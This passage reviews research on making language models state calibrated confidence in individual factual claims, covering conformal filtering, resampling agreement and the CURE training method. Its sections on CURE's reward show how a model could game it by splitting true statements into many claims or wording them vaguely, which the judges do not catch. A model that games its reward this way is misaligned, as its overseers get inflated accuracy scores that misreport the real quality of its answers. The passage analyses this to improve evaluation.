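For GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, 96.4% of answers met the standard, but only 9.7% had any content. Since 3.6% of all answers failed, about 63% of the non-empty answers were fully supported. This pooled figure is lower than the one in the last column, which averages the rate over the 100 divisions.

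The small calibration set helps explain why the filter removes so much. With 30 answers and a 95% target, *k* is 31 × 0.95 rounded up, which is 30. The threshold is therefore the score of the single highest-scoring false claim in the calibration set, which could be a model mistake, an extraction error or a wrong label. The expected success rate is 30/31, or 96.8%, which agrees well with the measured rates.

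A better score would help. Rehman and Yeh score each claim by multiplying a document's similarity to the question by its similarity to the claim, then taking the highest product across all documents. This measures relevance more than truth, since a sentence with the wrong year can be almost as similar to a document as one with the right year. For GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, raising the target from 85% to 95% reduced the supported share of kept claims from 88.6% to 82.1%.

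Agreement between resampled answers has a different weakness, which is that a model can repeat the same mistake in every sample. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models the same trivia questions and drew three additional answers to each. All three repeated the original mistake for four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight. If agreement is the only score, a claim with such an error gets the highest possible score, so no threshold can remove it without removing every other claim too.

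In Rehman and Yeh's study, each model split its own answers and labelled the resulting claims, so the differences between Llama and GPT-4o-mini reflect both the quality of their answers and how each model splits and judges them. Rehman and Yeh list model-dependent decomposition as a limitation.

### Training a model to write its own claims

A model can also write the claims and confidences itself, as in *Think Through Uncertainty* by Xin Liu and Lu Wang. Their method, CURE, writes the final answer from the claims given a confidence of at least 0.8.

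Training has three stages. The model first learns the format from examples. Reinforcement learning then rewards relevant, verifiable claims that match its reasoning. Finally, the model learns to calibrate its confidence from pairs of outputs with the same claims. In the preferred output, another language model has raised the confidence of correct claims and lowered that of incorrect ones. Because the claims are the same, differences in calibration can't come from how the answer was split.

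The last stage rewards factual accuracy. For claims with labels *z₁*, …, *z_N*, the reward is

$$r = \sum_{k=1}^{N}(z_k - 0.6)$$

if the output passes the format and quality checks, and −1 if it doesn't. The training algorithm compares several outputs for the same question and reinforces those with higher rewards. It leaves out the parts of the text that express confidence, so that this stage doesn't directly reward a change in the scores.

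A true claim earns 0.4 and a false one costs 0.6. The penalty discourages claims that are less than 60% likely to be true, but it doesn't discourage the model from splitting a true statement:

| Content of a statement | Reward as one claim | Reward as three claims |
|---|---|---|
| Three true parts | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Two true parts and one false | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Three false parts | −0.6 | −1.8 |

The model can increase its reward by splitting information it is likely to get right into more claims and leaving the rest merged. Vague wording also raises its expected reward, because a vague claim is more likely to be true and, if true, receives the same 0.4 as a precise one. A penalty of 1 would remove the gain from splitting true claims, but a true claim would then receive 0 and a false one −1, so the model's safest choice would be to write very little. Liu and Wang found that a penalty of 1 made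 the model too conservative and reduced recall.

### Do the quality checks prevent splitting?

Automatic judges score each output on relevance, verifiability and faithfulness to the reasoning, and it has to score more than 0.7 on each. The relevance judge compares the answer with one it generates itself, the verifiability judge checks for specific, objective statements of fact, and the faithfulness judge compares each claim with the reasoning.

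The judges' instructions don't cover the size or number of claims, or whether claims overlap. "Mara Lind was elected to the council" and "Mara Lind was elected to the council in 1989" could both pass if the reasoning contains both. The relevance judge has instructions to ignore length.

The first stage also encourages long lists. The prompt for generating training examples asks for 20 or more claims, and Liu and Wang keep the longest well-formed output of five. One worked example in the prompt gives a confidence of 0.4 to an uncertain death toll and then 0.95 to a vaguer claim about the same deaths.

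This shows that the model could increase its reward by splitting claims, but not that it did. The main results don't give the number of claims per answer or the amount of information in each. In a separate test against reference facts, recall stayed close to the original model's, which is some evidence that the model didn't limit itself to a few easy statements. It doesn't rule out splitting, because three claims can cover a fact as well as one. Counting the claims after each stage would be a simple check, and running a filter like Core before adding up the reward would remove the gain from repeated claims.

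Liu and Wang also tried rewarding accuracy and calibration together, by adding 1 − (*z* − *p*)² for a claim with stated confidence *p*. Their models became overconfident, with about 95% of scores above 0.9. They attribute this mainly to the growing majority of correct claims and to the difficulty of learning calibration from whole outputs. The combined reward also has a stronger incentive to add claims. If a claim's confidence matches its chance of being true, its expected reward is

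$$p + 1 - p(1-p) - 0.6 = 0.4 + p^2,$$

which is positive even for a claim that is almost certainly false.

### Gains and losses on biographies

The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, the base model. Each stage builds on the one above it.

| Stage | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.7% | 0.124 | 0.239 | 0.691 |
| Learning the format from examples | 51.5% | 0.361 | 0.395 | 0.620 |
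| Reward for relevance and other checks | 49.2% | 0.438 | 0.446 | 0.618 |
| Confidence training | 64.7% | 0.195 | 0.266 | 0.688 |
| Accuracy training | 65.9% | 0.189 | 0.268 | 0.676 |

Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points from the first row to the last, while all three measures of confidence got worse. Liu and Wang argue that the original model's ECE is low because it gives uniformly low scores to claims that are often wrong, and they put more weight on AUROC. That is a fair criticism of ECE, but AUROC fell slightly too. The trained model's Brier score is also higher than the 0.225 it would get if every claim had a score of 0.659, the overall accuracy.

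The first and last rows measure different kinds of claims. VeriScore's extractor split the original model's answers into claims, and the confidence scores came from the token probabilities of the matching words. The trained model wrote its own claims and stated its own confidence, so Liu and Wang skipped the extraction step. The change from 45.7% to 65.9% therefore reflects both training and a change of decomposer, and the change in ECE also reflects a different confidence signal. It also isn't clear whether the figures cover every claim or only those that passed the 0.8 filter, since filtering alone would raise accuracy.

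The lower four rows make a better comparison because the model wrote the claims in all of them. From the format stage to the end of training, accuracy rose by 14 points, ECE fell by almost half and AUROC rose from 0.620 to 0.676. Confidence training accounts for most of the improvement. But the claims could still have become smaller or easier from one stage to the next.

The training targets may contribute to the remaining overconfidence. Liu and Wang set the target confidence at about 0.5 when the evidence is inconclusive. VeriScore counts such claims as incorrect. If the evaluation does too, a model that learned the target perfectly would look overconfident by about 0.5 on each one.

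Results were better on FactBench, a set of questions that tend to produce false statements, where ECE fell from 0.162 to 0.136 and AUROC rose from 0.541 to 0.667 between the original and the fully trained model. The same change in claims and signals also affects this comparison.

### Self-written claims without training

Meyer and colleagues tested stated confidence without any training. DeepSeek Flash wrote five claims about each of 20 people, with a confidence for each claim. Claude Sonnet 5 then compared the 100 claims with Wikipedia, without seeing the confidence scores. It judged 83 supported and 5 contradicted, and couldn't decide the other 12.

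Supported claims had a mean confidence of 0.919 and contradicted ones 0.830. The AUROC of 0.884 isn't comparable with CURE's 0.676, because Meyer and colleagues left out the undecided claims and had only five false ones. Moving one false claim from the bottom of the ranking to the top would lower AUROC by 0.2. Sonnet had marked 20 claims as contradicted, but a manual check overturned 15 of those verdicts.

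Fixing the number of claims prevents a model from gaining by writing more of them, but the model can still choose the easiest facts. Five claims about a famous person may all be ones that almost any model would get right. Of the 88 claims with a clear label, 94% were supported and mean confidence was 91%, so the model looks slightly underconfident on the facts it chose to state.

The wording of the request for confidence also matters. In their trivia experiment, Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked for its confidence using equivalent wordings. For between 4% and 9% of the answers, rewording moved the confidence across 0.8, the threshold CURE uses to decide which claims to show the reader.

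A fairer test of self-written claims would use one external decomposer to split the final answers of both the original and the trained model, and score all the claims with the same signal. The researchers could then match each external claim to the trained model's own list and check whether the model's stated confidence still fits. If the model looked better calibrated only on the claims it had written itself, the improvement would probably come from how it divided up the answer.
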